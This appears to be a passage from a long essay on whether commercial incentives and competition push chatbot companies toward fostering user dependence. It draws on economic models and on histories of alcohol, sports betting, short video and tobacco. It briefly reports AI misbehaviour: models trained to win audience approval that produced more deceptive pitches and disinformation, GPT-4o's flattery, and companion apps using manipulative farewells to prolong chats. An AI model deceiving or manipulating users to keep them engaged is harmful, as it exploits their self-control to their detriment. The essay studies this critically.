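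The bids for Character.AI in 2026 came to a small fraction of that valuation. At the December auction, the winning bid for the app, brand and models was worth a little over $32 million, and Disney bid another $20 million to license some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November and backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the app running, without the accounts of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval, and the hearing is set for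 7 and 8 December.

### Two models of advertising and subscription

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how a company should combine ads with subscriptions. Both account for the cost of computing, which older models of television and newspapers did not need to do.

Ji and colleagues study a company with no competitors that offers several plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. Quality means how capable the model is, how long it reasons or how many messages the plan includes, and each improvement costs more than the last. Ads make the service less useful, for instance because people trust sponsored recommendations less or hold back private details. But higher quality also makes the ads more valuable, because a better model can match products more closely to what someone needs. Users differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell how much any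 particular user values it.

That last assumption drives most of the results. If the company improves its cheap plan, some people on the expensive plan will switch down. So the company values serving a person of type θ at less than θ, the amount that person gains from better quality:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of people who value quality less than θ does, and f(θ) is how densely people are concentrated around θ. The fraction is the revenue the company gives up on everyone above θ. If people are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then v(θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative for anyone below one half. A company that earns money only from subscriptions would then offer nothing useful to half the population, even though they would benefit and some would pay.

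Advertising lets a company earn money from people at the bottom of the market who pay nothing, and some of them get a useful service for the first time. But when the company offers partly ad-funded plans alongside ad-free ones, the plans in the middle get worse. People at the top then have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues also find cases where a moderate cap on advertising is better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit, since a ban would remove the revenue that pays for the free service.

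Zhang, Jiao and colleagues model a user over time. Each time she asks a question, the company decides whether to include an ad with its answer, and she then either uses the answer or goes elsewhere. Answers without ads add to her stock of good experience, which makes her more likely to stay and eventually to subscribe. Answers with ads add to a stock of ad exposure, which makes her more likely to leave for good but can also push her towards an ad-free subscription.

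In simplified form, the company should show an ad when

P × R > L

where P is the chance that she uses the answer, R is what the ad then earns, and L is what the ad takes off the value of her future custom. For example, with invented numbers, an ad worth 2 cents and an 80% chance that she reads the answer bring in 1.6 cents. The company should show the ad if it would cost 1 cent in future revenue, but not if it would cost 3. Compute drops out of the immediate comparison because both answers cost the same to produce. In simulations, heavy advertising brought in more money at first but left the company with fewer users and subscribers later, and switching to ad-free answers afterwards did not undo the damage. Better outside alternatives tilt the decision further towards ad-free answers.

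Neither model includes a self-control problem. In Ji and colleagues' model, users choose a plan once, knowing what it is worth to them, and have no past use that could shape what they want. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues do include something like a habit, since past use builds a stock of experience that makes future use more likely. This works much like Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption, except that the experience stock never fades. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues treat it as the result of good service, and conclude that companies have reason to improve the user's experience.

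That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the company can only add ads, which users dislike, or leave them out. If the company could also build up the stock with teasers or guilt, the same equations would favour doing so, because they include whether the user stays but not whether she is glad to have stayed.

Both models also leave out users' choice of how long to talk, which is central to this question. In Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' model, a subscriber costs the company the same amount in every period, so no one on a flat fee can raise the company's costs by talking longer. In Ji and colleagues' model, the company sets the usage allowance, and users don't decide how much of it to use.

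Self-control problems would probably make the ad-funded plan look better to users than it is. Someone who expects to chat for twenty minutes a day might reasonably accept ads to save $10 a month. If she then chats for an hour, she sees three times as many ads as she expected, and the company earns three times as much from her.

### What changes as computing gets cheaper

Computing costs have been falling quickly. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that the price of models of a given ability has fallen sharply, and Sacra reports that Character.AI halved its cost per token (a small piece of text) in January 2026. In the invented example, suppose the computing cost, c, falls from 5 cents an hour to 1. The weak ads that lost 2 cents an hour now earn 2 cents. The flat subscription still loses money on each extra hour, but only 1 cent, so a feature that makes people chat longer needs to prevent far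 fewer cancellations to be worthwhile.

Cheaper computing therefore weakens the main financial reason to keep conversations short, whatever the revenue model. Under advertising, it makes some unprofitable hours of conversation profitable. Under a flat fee, a lower computing cost (c) never makes an extra hour profitable by itself, so the company has an incentive to prolong conversations only if doing so helps it retain subscribers.

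Ji and colleagues' model adds a reason for optimism. When quality becomes cheaper to provide, the company in the model improves its service and shows fewer ads to people on partly ad-funded plans, because ads now detract from a more valuable service. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, since each remaining ad is worth more next to a better answer. If that is right, an advertising business can grow without needing more of people's time. But the company in the model has no way to make people stay longer, so the model can't show that a real company would choose not to.

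Companies may also spend the savings on features that need more computing. Character.AI was promoting a feature that animates its characters in video, which takes much more computing than text. A companion with a face and a voice might cost as much per hour in 2027 as a text-only one did in 2024, and users might find it harder to stop talking to.

If Character.AI's computing had cost $2.5 million a month, a quarter of its 2025 bill, revenue in its best month would have covered computing and salaries, with about $300,000 left for other costs. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will pay about a fortieth of the 2023 valuation in cash, and will need much less profit from each hour of use to earn its money back.

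## Does competition restrain the incentive or sharpen it?

The calculations so far left out rivals. Competition should make a company wary of driving users away, since they can go elsewhere, but it also lets the company gain by taking users' time from its rivals. Legal scholars disagree about which effect is stronger in manipulative design. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of their work, describes two camps. One blames a lack of competition, because users of a dominant platform have few good alternatives. The other blames competition, because a company that doesn't exploit its customers' weaknesses may lose out to one that does. An economic model shows how both could be right.

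### A market where firms choose how addictive to be

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, describe a market of free services that earn money from users' time. It works in three steps:

1. Each firm chooses the addictiveness of its service, d.
2. A user sees these choices and decides which services to join. She can join several.
3. She divides her time among the services she has joined.

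Addictiveness has a special meaning here. A higher d makes a service less worth joining, but once the user has joined, it makes each further minute more valuable to her. In the paper's own example, a user who spends time a on a service gets

u = 1 − e^−(a−d)

and each unit of time costs her 0.5, because she could have done something else with it. She gets as much from a units of an addictive service as from a − d units of a harmless one. The first d units only bring her back to zero, much as a smoker's first cigarette of the day relieves a craving that smoking caused. Since she starts from further down, the next minute is worth more to her. Ichihashi and Kim derive this from habit formation, with a far-sighted self who decides what to join and short-sighted selves who decide how long to stay.

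There are then two opposing forces. The first is business stealing. Suppose a user divides 0.6 units of time equally between two harmless services. If one firm raises its service's addictiveness to 0.02, she will spend 0.31 units there and 0.29 with the rival. The firm has taken time from its rival without increasing her total, and she now gets less out of both services.

The second force is that each firm must keep its service worth joining. If a firm makes its service too addictive, the user can drop it and spend the time on a rival's service. Each competing firm therefore raises its addictiveness until the user is indifferent between keeping its service and dropping it. A monopolist is less at risk of losing the user, whose only alternative is to go without.

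### Two cases with opposite results

If a monopolist's service were not addictive, the user would choose to spend about 0.69 units of time on it, but she has only 0.6, so she spends all of it there. The monopolist can't gain any more of her time by making the service addictive. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a firm with nothing to gain does what is best for the user, so it sets addictiveness, d, at zero. Her surplus, which is what she gets from the service minus the value of the time she spends on it, is 1 − e^−0.6 − 0.3, or about 0.151.

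With two rivals, she must be indifferent between using both for 0.3 units each and using one for 0.6:

2(1 − e^−(0.3−d)) − 0.3 = 1 − e^−(0.6−d) − 0.3

This gives d ≈ 0.070 and a surplus of about 0.112. She has twice as many services to choose from and is worse off.

If the user instead has 1.2 units of time, a harmless service would fill only 0.69 of them, so a monopolist can gain by making its service addictive. It makes the service more addictive until she is barely willing to join. Two rivals can't go as far, because she could drop either one and use the other.

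| Time available | Firms | Addictiveness | Time on each service | User's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.6 | 0.151 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.070 | 0.3 | 0.112 |
| 1.2 | One | 0.307 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Two | 0.207 | 0.6 | 0.050 |

In this example, competition starts to help the user when she has about 0.81 units of time. It stops helping at 2 units, when she has enough time to use both services as much as she likes. Dropping one then doesn't improve the other, so each firm behaves like a monopolist and her surplus is zero again. In the case with 1.2 units, competition also raises her total use from 1.0 to 1.2 while making her better off, so a rise in minutes is a poor sign of harm here too.

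The effect of competition depends on whether addictive features create extra use or only move it from one firm to another. If a teenager already spends every free evening on her phone, a more addictive chatbot can gain her time only by taking it from another app, and competition does the most damage in cases like this. A retired man with long empty evenings might add hours of conversation, and a monopolist would have the most reason to make him do so.

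More competition can make services more addictive. Ichihashi and Kim show that, under a fairly mild condition and for any fixed amount of time, enough competing services will be more addictive than the same services under a single owner. Models of other digital markets give no general answer. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) finds an ambiguous link between competition and users' well-being when platforms compete through recommendations. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) constructs a case in which adding a better all-round AI model leaves users slightly worse off on average.

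The bad result occurs only if firms compete through features that make a service less appealing to new users. If a feature both attracts people and keeps them, as better answers do, competition improves the service no matter how much time people have. This is the strongest reason to expect competition among general assistants to go well.

### Time limits, agreements and prices

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competing firms would set addictiveness to zero if each user could join only one service. A firm would then have to persuade the user to choose it over its rivals, and could not take some of her time from them later.

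If addictive features are expensive enough to build, firms would earn more under a joint cap on them. Each firm spends money to draw users' time away from the others, and these efforts largely cancel out. A firm that held back alone would lose users' time to its rivals. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to a common pasture that every farmer overgrazes, except that users can leave.

A legal limit on total use can also help. In the example with two rivals, cutting the user's time from 1.2 units to 0.6 would lower addictiveness from 0.207 to 0.070 and more than double her surplus, from 0.050 to 0.112. The firms would still compete to take the remaining time from each other, so no limit on total use could bring addictiveness to zero. A separate limit on each service could eliminate it. If she could spend at most 0.6 of her 1.2 units on each service, neither firm could take time from the other, and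 her surplus would be about 0.302.

These gains come from changing what firms build, so one person who limits her own use doesn't get them. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment instead valued their limits as a way to control themselves.

In the model, a firm that charges everyone a fixed price to join earns nothing from extra time, so it sets addictiveness at zero. But the user can still end up worse off because she has to pay. With 0.6 units of time, two rivals could each charge about 0.067, leaving her a surplus of 0.084, less than the 0.112 she got from the free, mildly addictive services. When services are addictive, she gains more by dropping one and spending the time on the other, so the firms have to offer her a better deal to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services leave users better off than paid ones whenever the total time people spend is fixed and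 there are at least two firms.

A chatbot subscription differs from this fixed price because subscribers decide every month whether to renew. The model doesn't include renewals, so it leaves out what a company gains when people find it hard to cancel, and it makes subscriptions look safer than they are. The model also leaves out compute cost, which can make an extra hour of use unprofitable for a chatbot company.

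### Do users see it coming?

Competition restrains firms in this model only because users know how addictive a service is before they join. Ichihashi and Kim say the model suits people who know they are susceptible to addictive features and may therefore stay away. Most chatbot users probably don't fit this description. People in OpenAI's test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that others later ridiculed, and hinting at "one more thing" after a goodbye kept people chatting without putting them off the app.

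In the 2020 phone experiment, participants foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation they would feel. Suppose the users in the example likewise notice only three-quarters of a service's addictiveness when they decide whether to join. With 0.6 units of time, two rivals could raise addictiveness from 0.070 to 0.093, and the user's surplus would fall to about 0.074. With 1.2 units, they could raise it to 0.276, and her surplus would be −0.047, leaving her worse off than if she had never joined. A monopolist would leave her with −0.051, so competition would hardly protect her. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how well people foresee the pull of a chatbot.

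Naivety also affects prices. In 2004, DellaVigna and Malmendier analysed how firms sell to people who underestimate their own self-control problems. When a good gives pleasure now and does harm later, the firm earns most by charging more for each use than it costs to provide, because naive buyers don't expect to use it much. The firm also gains from switching costs and delayed fees.

Suppose a woman expects to buy two packs of messages a month for a companion app but will buy ten. Each pack costs a company 50 cents to supply. An honest company sells packs at cost, so she expects to pay $1 a month. Its rival gives away two packs a month and charges $2 for each one after that. She expects to pay nothing, chooses the rival, and pays $16. A third company trying to attract her gains little by cutting the price of the eighth pack, because she doesn't expect to buy it.

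*Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) shows that when buyers don't foresee how using a product now will change what they want later, a firm profits most by charging a fixed fee, selling the first units below cost and selling later units above it. Even under perfect competition, firms keep this pricing and lower only the fixed fee. Competition therefore saves customers some money but doesn't remove the high price on heavy use.

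If a habit mostly adds to the pleasure of using a product, naive customers undervalue it when they sign up and do better than they expected. If it mostly does harm, Triviza finds that the firm can take more from them than the product is worth. Heidhues and Kőszegi reach a similar conclusion about loans in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*. In the competitive market they model, naive borrowers get cheap basic terms, borrow too much, and then pay large penalties for late repayment, which is consistent with how many credit cards work.

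### When a company mistakes use for satisfaction

Companies can also serve users badly without trying to exploit them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take them away.

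In their model, a user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. The deliberate side decides whether to visit, and its benefit is what counts. The model describes posts and videos, but it works equally well for a chatbot's replies. After each reply, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep her there, with probability p after each reply. Each reply is worth v while she is still interested, and W is what she could have got by doing something else. On average,

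number of replies = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, she reads 10 replies and gets a benefit of 5. If the company adds teasers that raise p to 0.8, she reads 14 replies but her benefit falls to 1. If the company instead improves its answers so that q rises to about 0.93, she also reads 14 replies, but her benefit rises to 7. An A/B test that counts replies, as the label in Chai's filter did, would score the two changes equally.

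If the company keeps raising p, her use climbs to 15 replies, at which point her benefit is zero. If p rises further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only p, the setting that maximises use gives the user no benefit. The company would see use grow steadily and then people abruptly quit, with no warning in the figures. However, a moderate amount of a feature that raises p can leave users better off if it also makes each reply more valuable.

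The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but fails because it can observe only what they do. Competition helps somewhat, because a good rival raises W. If W were 1.2, a user would quit at 12.5 replies instead of 15, leaving the platform less room to go wrong. But this works only if her deliberate side correctly judges what a visit will be like. The model also leaves out how past use changes later wishes, so it describes a self-control problem rather than dependence.

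### One chatbot or several, and the cost of leaving

Ichihashi and Kim's result for a single service may not be reassuring, even for people who use only one chatbot, because they still divide their time between it and other services, such as videos and games, that compete for the same evening. Other people may use more than one chatbot, such as ChatGPT for work and a companion app at night. OpenAI's figures on time spent suggest that use is concentrated on ChatGPT, but they don't show how many chatbots each person uses.

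The result for a single service also assumes that a firm fixes its design before anyone joins. A chatbot company can change its model at any time, including after a user has told the chatbot about two years of her life. If leaving means losing that record, the company can make the chatbot somewhat worse without driving her away.

As a rough illustration, suppose a user in the example has 0.6 units of time, already uses both services, and faces a switching cost of 0.05 if she drops either one. The two firms could then raise addictiveness from 0.070 to 0.118. Her surplus would fall from 0.112 to 0.032, a loss larger than the switching cost, even though she never switches.

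Memory also makes a chatbot better. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that d could stand for the personal data a service collects. Having to hand over data makes people less willing to join, but the service can use it to make each hour more valuable to them. Chatbot memory is similar, except that it builds up one conversation at a time, so a user may never weigh all the drawbacks of becoming tied to one company.

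Competition is therefore likely to protect new users better than established ones. In the advertising model by Zhang and colleagues, pressure from rivals is also strongest when users haven't yet subscribed, because they can take each question elsewhere.

### Training models to win over an audience

There is little direct evidence of what competition does to chatbots. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closest to testing it experimentally. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions and, in some runs, also trained them to predict the audience's reasons. They then tested the trained models against the originals and used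 GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

The trained models usually won more often, and harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts. The trained model won about 57.5% of contests against the original, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but sounds more alarming than the rates. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method.

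The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). So the experiment is fairly good evidence that training a model to win approval can produce behaviour nobody asked for, as OpenAI's experience with sycophancy also suggests.

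The experiment is much weaker evidence about markets. Each simulated customer chose once and never came back. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. A real buyer might return the case and shop elsewhere next time, but the simulated customers could not. The experiment therefore included the pressure to win customers without most of what might restrain it. It also did not measure dependence or length of use.

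### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after they protested. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built up with GPT-4o. These users faced a switching cost even though they hadn't changed companies.

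*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both. The study calls the second pattern "instrumental dependency", but it is closer to reliance as defined earlier. One person wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to business. Neither figure shows how many people had tried to use GPT-4o less and failed.

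OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome GPT-4o's removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among GPT-5's improvements. OpenAI nevertheless brought GPT-4o back. It later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to a new model (OpenAI, 2026). It also based the friendlier personality of October 2025 on what people had liked about GPT-4o.

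OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after customers complained, and a defender of competition could say that the company listened to them. But OpenAI itself associated GPT-4o with more unhealthy reliance. When attached users are also paying customers, the pressure that makes a company responsive can also make it harder to withdraw a product for their protection. Nick Turley's memo to employees shows that OpenAI was thinking about competition that autumn, but not that fear of rivals brought GPT-4o back.

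OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If the percentage refers to all 900 million weekly users, it represents about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of the 50 million subscribers.

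量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes GPT-4o supporters still campaigning in October to save the model. One proposed that OpenAI publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, but people also complain about losing models that don't. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced that retirement in November, fans called the replacement inferior. Part of the anger over GPT-4o may therefore have been ordinary dislike of change.

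ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which suggests that a general assistant can disappoint its most attached users and still grow. That would be much harder for a companion app, because attached users may be most of its paying customers.

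## What happened when other habit-forming goods were sold in open competition?

Chatbots are too new to show how decades of competition affect a habit-forming product. Alcohol, gambling and social media have longer histories, and in each, competition grew at a known time or varies from place to place. Rival sellers can increase use by charging less, making the product easier to get, advertising more, or redesigning it to be harder to put down. The worry about chatbots is redesign. Anyone with a phone can already use one for free, so there is less room for lower prices and easier access to increase use.

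### Alcohol and the state shop

In Sweden, only the state-owned chain Systembolaget may sell drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol to take home. It closes on Sundays, does not try to maximise profit, and is mandated to reduce the harm from drinking. In *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*, Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues (2018) modelled the effects of replacing it with private sellers. They estimated that with private liquor stores, Swedes would drink 20% more and 763 more people a year would die from alcohol, a rise of 47%. With sales in every grocery store, they estimated that drinking would rise by 31% and deaths by 1,234 a year.

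These are forecasts, but other places have ended a monopoly. An American review that Stockwell and colleagues cite covered 17 studies of 12 such changes and found a median rise of 44.4% in sales per head of the drinks that private shops could now sell. The results ranged from no change to a rise of 305%. Some of the increase may have come from people switching drinks, such as from beer to wine. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of reviews, reports that the earlier reviews agreed that privatisation increased excessive drinking, but rates their quality as low. It seems fairly safe to conclude that privatisation increases drinking, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

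Washington State moved spirits sales to private shops in June 2012, but the evidence from it is of limited use here. *Recreational cannabis legalization and alcohol purchasing* found that, after the state legalised cannabis, households there bought 24% more spirits and 12% less wine than households in a comparison state. Voters approved cannabis only months after the liquor stores changed hands, so the study, which was not designed to separate the effects of the two changes, can't show how much of the difference came from privatisation.

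The Swedish model predicts extra drinking partly because Stockwell and colleagues assumed that private liquor stores would bring three times as many shops, 44% longer opening hours from Monday to Saturday, Sunday trading, and more advertising. Prices would also change. The average beer would cost 4.9% more, because private shops are less efficient or take a larger margin, while the cheapest beer would cost 19.9% less. Based on the estimates they use for how buyers respond to prices, the higher average price would cut beer sales by about 4%, and the lower price of the cheapest beer would raise them by about 28%.

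Observed results from Canada also point to access as a factor. *Alcohol beverage control, privatization and the geographic distribution of alcohol outlets* reports that Alberta went from 310 liquor outlets to 983 within ten years of privatising, and that in British Columbia alcohol-related deaths rose by 3.25% for every 20% increase in the density of private stores.

In the Swedish model, only the retailer changes. The drinks stay the same, and brewers and distillers already compete with each other in the state's stores. Systembolaget also sells less than it could because the state wants it to, which a private monopolist would not do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more sellers. The alcohol studies are therefore decent evidence that restricting access reduces harm, but almost no evidence about whether competition makes a product more habit-forming.

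### Online sports betting after 2018

In May 2018, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept sports betting out of most states. States then legalised it at different times, some only in casinos and other physical venues and others also on phones. Economists can therefore compare people in states that had just legalised betting with people in states that did so later or not at all.

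*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) examines the credit records of 4.4 million adults from 2016 to 2023. Three to four years after a state allowed online sports betting, bankruptcy filings were 25–30% higher than before. This is roughly 2 more filings per 10,000 people each quarter, up from about 7. The average amount of debt in collection rose by about 8%. Across all states that legalised sports betting in any form, bankruptcies did not rise measurably.

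The 2024 draft of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* found that credit card delinquencies fell in states with online betting, which the researchers attributed to banks cutting people's credit limits. In the published version, delinquencies rise. That version also estimates that adding online betting in a state with betting shops lowers the average credit score by about 12 points, compared with 0.7 points for legal betting in general. The delinquency result deserves little weight because it reversed when the analysis changed, but the damage from online betting appears in every version.

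Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, studied bank and card transactions from about 230,000 households. After sports betting was legalised, households put 14% less into investments, and each dollar sent to a betting app reduced investment by almost a dollar. Other gambling did not fall. Card debt among households with little spare money rose by 8% relative to better-off households. About two-thirds of bettors deposited money more than once, and their deposits grew over time. This pattern is consistent with habit formation, though people also bet more as they learn how the apps work.

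The most recent work agrees with earlier findings about debt but gives less clear evidence that bettors' habits deepen. Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, studied spending and credit records for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their summary, *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), reports that spending at online sportsbooks rises about tenfold after legalisation, and that the share of people seriously behind on a debt rises by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. Only about 3% of people take up betting. If the whole effect falls on them, their own rate rises by 10 points and roughly doubles. But deposits per bettor have been level since 2022, so the market has grown by adding bettors. Habits could still be deepening if established bettors deposit more each year while newcomers start small.

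Harm to health looks milder so far. Dolan (2026), in *Is legal online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment*, reports on a study that compared insurance claims in 22 states that legalised online betting with claims in 13 that allowed no sports betting. Outpatient visits and prescriptions for depression and anxiety rose modestly, but emergency visits and hospital stays did not change significantly. Dolan also mentions a 2026 economic analysis that found well-regulated legal betting had a net benefit once gains to the economy were counted.

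All of these studies compare legal betting with no legal betting, or betting on phones with betting in shops. A better test of competition would compare states where many firms take bets online with states that licensed only one. Several states licensed a single firm, and the totals that Hollenbeck and colleagues list allow a rough comparison. The table shows the amount wagered online per resident, up to about mid-2023, in the five states that opened online betting in the second half of 2019, using populations from the 2020 census.

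| State | Firms taking bets online | Wagered online per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Many | $1,670 |
| Indiana | Many | $1,620 |
| New Hampshire | One | $1,340 |
| Rhode Island | One | $740 |
| Oregon | One | $300 |

People bet less in all three states with a single operator than in the two with competing firms. This is consistent with competition expanding gambling, but five states are too few to establish it. New Hampshire drew customers from Massachusetts, Oregon's operator took no bets on college sports, and West Virginia, where several firms compete, took only about $790 per resident despite starting a year earlier. Even if the states were otherwise alike, the difference in wagers would not explain why people bet more, because competing firms offer better odds and sign-up bonuses and also advertise heavily.

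Betting apps themselves have changed too. In 2019, FanDuel introduced bets that combine several outcomes within one game, and its rivals copied them. According to CBS News' *The addiction of online sports gambling*, FanDuel and DraftKings now face lawsuits over how they designed their apps. None of the studies of household finances separates the effect of such features from the effect of being able to bet by phone. I suspect easier access caused most of the damage, since the damage was so small in states with only physical premises.

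### How short video spread

Social media was already free and on people's phones when TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, so the main change afterwards was in the product. TikTok's main feed shows short videos by strangers, picked by an algorithm that predicts what the viewer will most want to see next. Meta added a near copy, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts.

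Meta's motive for copying TikTok is unusually well documented because Meta had to defend itself against a monopoly charge. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta did it to keep users on its apps. Meta had estimated that installing TikTok led Facebook users to spend 17–26% less time on Facebook. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and also gave up advertising revenue, because Reels carried fewer ads than the feed it displaced. Meta was accepting lower revenue per minute to win back users' time, which is what Ichihashi and Kim call business stealing, or an attempt to undo it.

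People readily shift their time between these apps when one becomes unavailable. When India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Instagram rose by 150% within nine months, compared with about 25% in a weighted average of similar countries. When TikTok went dark in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram at least 58% more than on earlier weekends. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition does the most damage when firms mostly take users' time from one another.

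Meta also withheld Reels from a random group of Instagram users and found that those who had it spent 48% more time on the app. Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time there. Adding Reels therefore increased use far more than removing ads, which is the closest equivalent these apps have to cutting their price to zero.

The court described Meta as giving its customers what they want. Users told Meta in surveys they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook showed them 20% more or 20% fewer of these posts, their time on the app barely changed. The judge took behaviour to be a better guide to what users wanted than the surveys. That is reasonable for deciding whether TikTok competes with Instagram, but it does not answer the question about dependence, because people can spend extra time on an app out of either liking or temptation.

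In Meta's experiment, people with Reels opened Instagram a little over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it, which is a small sign that they valued it more. But they also spent 48% more time on it, so each visit lasted roughly a third longer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse prolongs visits but doesn't start them, so the longer visits are weaker evidence of value than the more frequent ones. People also open apps out of habit, though, and the court had no evidence on whether anyone would have paid to limit their use.

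Meta might eventually have built Reels without TikTok, since faster phone networks and better algorithms made such feeds possible for everyone. But it was slow to do so while it faced less competition, and the format earned it less at first. The record strongly suggests to me that competition spread, within about three years, a feature that holds people's attention to companies that had done well without it. The trial did not test whether the feature left people worse off.

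Short video is the only one of these histories that is mainly about redesign. The alcohol studies don't cover redesign, and the gambling studies don't separate it from everything else that changed when betting moved to phones. Both sets of studies measure harm much better than the social media case does, but mostly harm from causes other than redesign.

### Cigarettes, and companies with little to fear

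Firms can make a product habit-forming even with little competition. A handful of companies sold nearly all American cigarettes in the second half of the twentieth century, and Philip Morris alone eventually had about half the market. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. They adjusted filters, paper and the tobacco blend to control how much nicotine smokers took in, and publicly denied doing so.

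This is a good objection to blaming competition, because a company with a large, secure share of smokers has every reason to keep them smoking, as the monopolist does in Ichihashi and Kim's model when users have time to spare. In China, a single state company makes nearly all of the cigarettes, and it sells more than any other company in the world. Comparing it with Systembolaget suggests that a monopoly protects people only if its owner wants them to consume less, and a government that depends on tobacco revenue may not want that.

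Although market power gave American cigarette makers a motive to engineer dependence, competition spread the methods among them. Philip Morris treated some of its tobacco with ammonia, and when sales of its Marlboro brand rose sharply, competitors analysed the cigarette to find out why and began using ammonia themselves. Scientists dispute how much ammonia affects the nicotine a smoker absorbs, but the companies copied what seemed to keep a successful rival's customers, much as Meta did in response to TikTok.

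### Safer products and help with stopping

Competition also gave smokers a less harmful source of nicotine. Small firms, which had no cigarette sales to protect, brought e-cigarettes to market before the big tobacco companies did. E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and the burning causes most of the harm from smoking. Cochrane, which reviews medical trials, has found that more smokers quit with e-cigarettes than with patches or gum.

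In 2015 a start-up in the same market launched Juul, which had a much higher concentration of nicotine than most e-cigarettes. It was easy to inhale and very popular with teenagers, and rivals raised their own concentrations to match. Competition had made each dose less harmful but the product harder to resist, so whether it helped depended on who took it up. Smokers who switched probably benefited a great deal, while teenagers who had never smoked acquired a nicotine habit.

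Tools for self-restraint usually come from companies that don't earn money from the habit. Drug companies sell nicotine gum. Some banks let customers block payments to bookmakers. Apple, which earns little from an extra hour on Instagram, added time limits for apps to the iPhone in 2018. These examples partly answer Gruber and Köszegi's doubt that markets would supply such tools, but many of the tools are weak. An adult can normally dismiss an iPhone's time limit with a tap or two, unlike the strictest limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

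Chatbot users can already set the same limits on a chatbot app. A rival companion app that doesn't pressure users to stay when they say goodbye would be closer to an e-cigarette. Flourish, which used no manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, is perhaps the closest example so far. But dependent users might not choose such a companion, given the protests when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model.

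### When people use a service because others do

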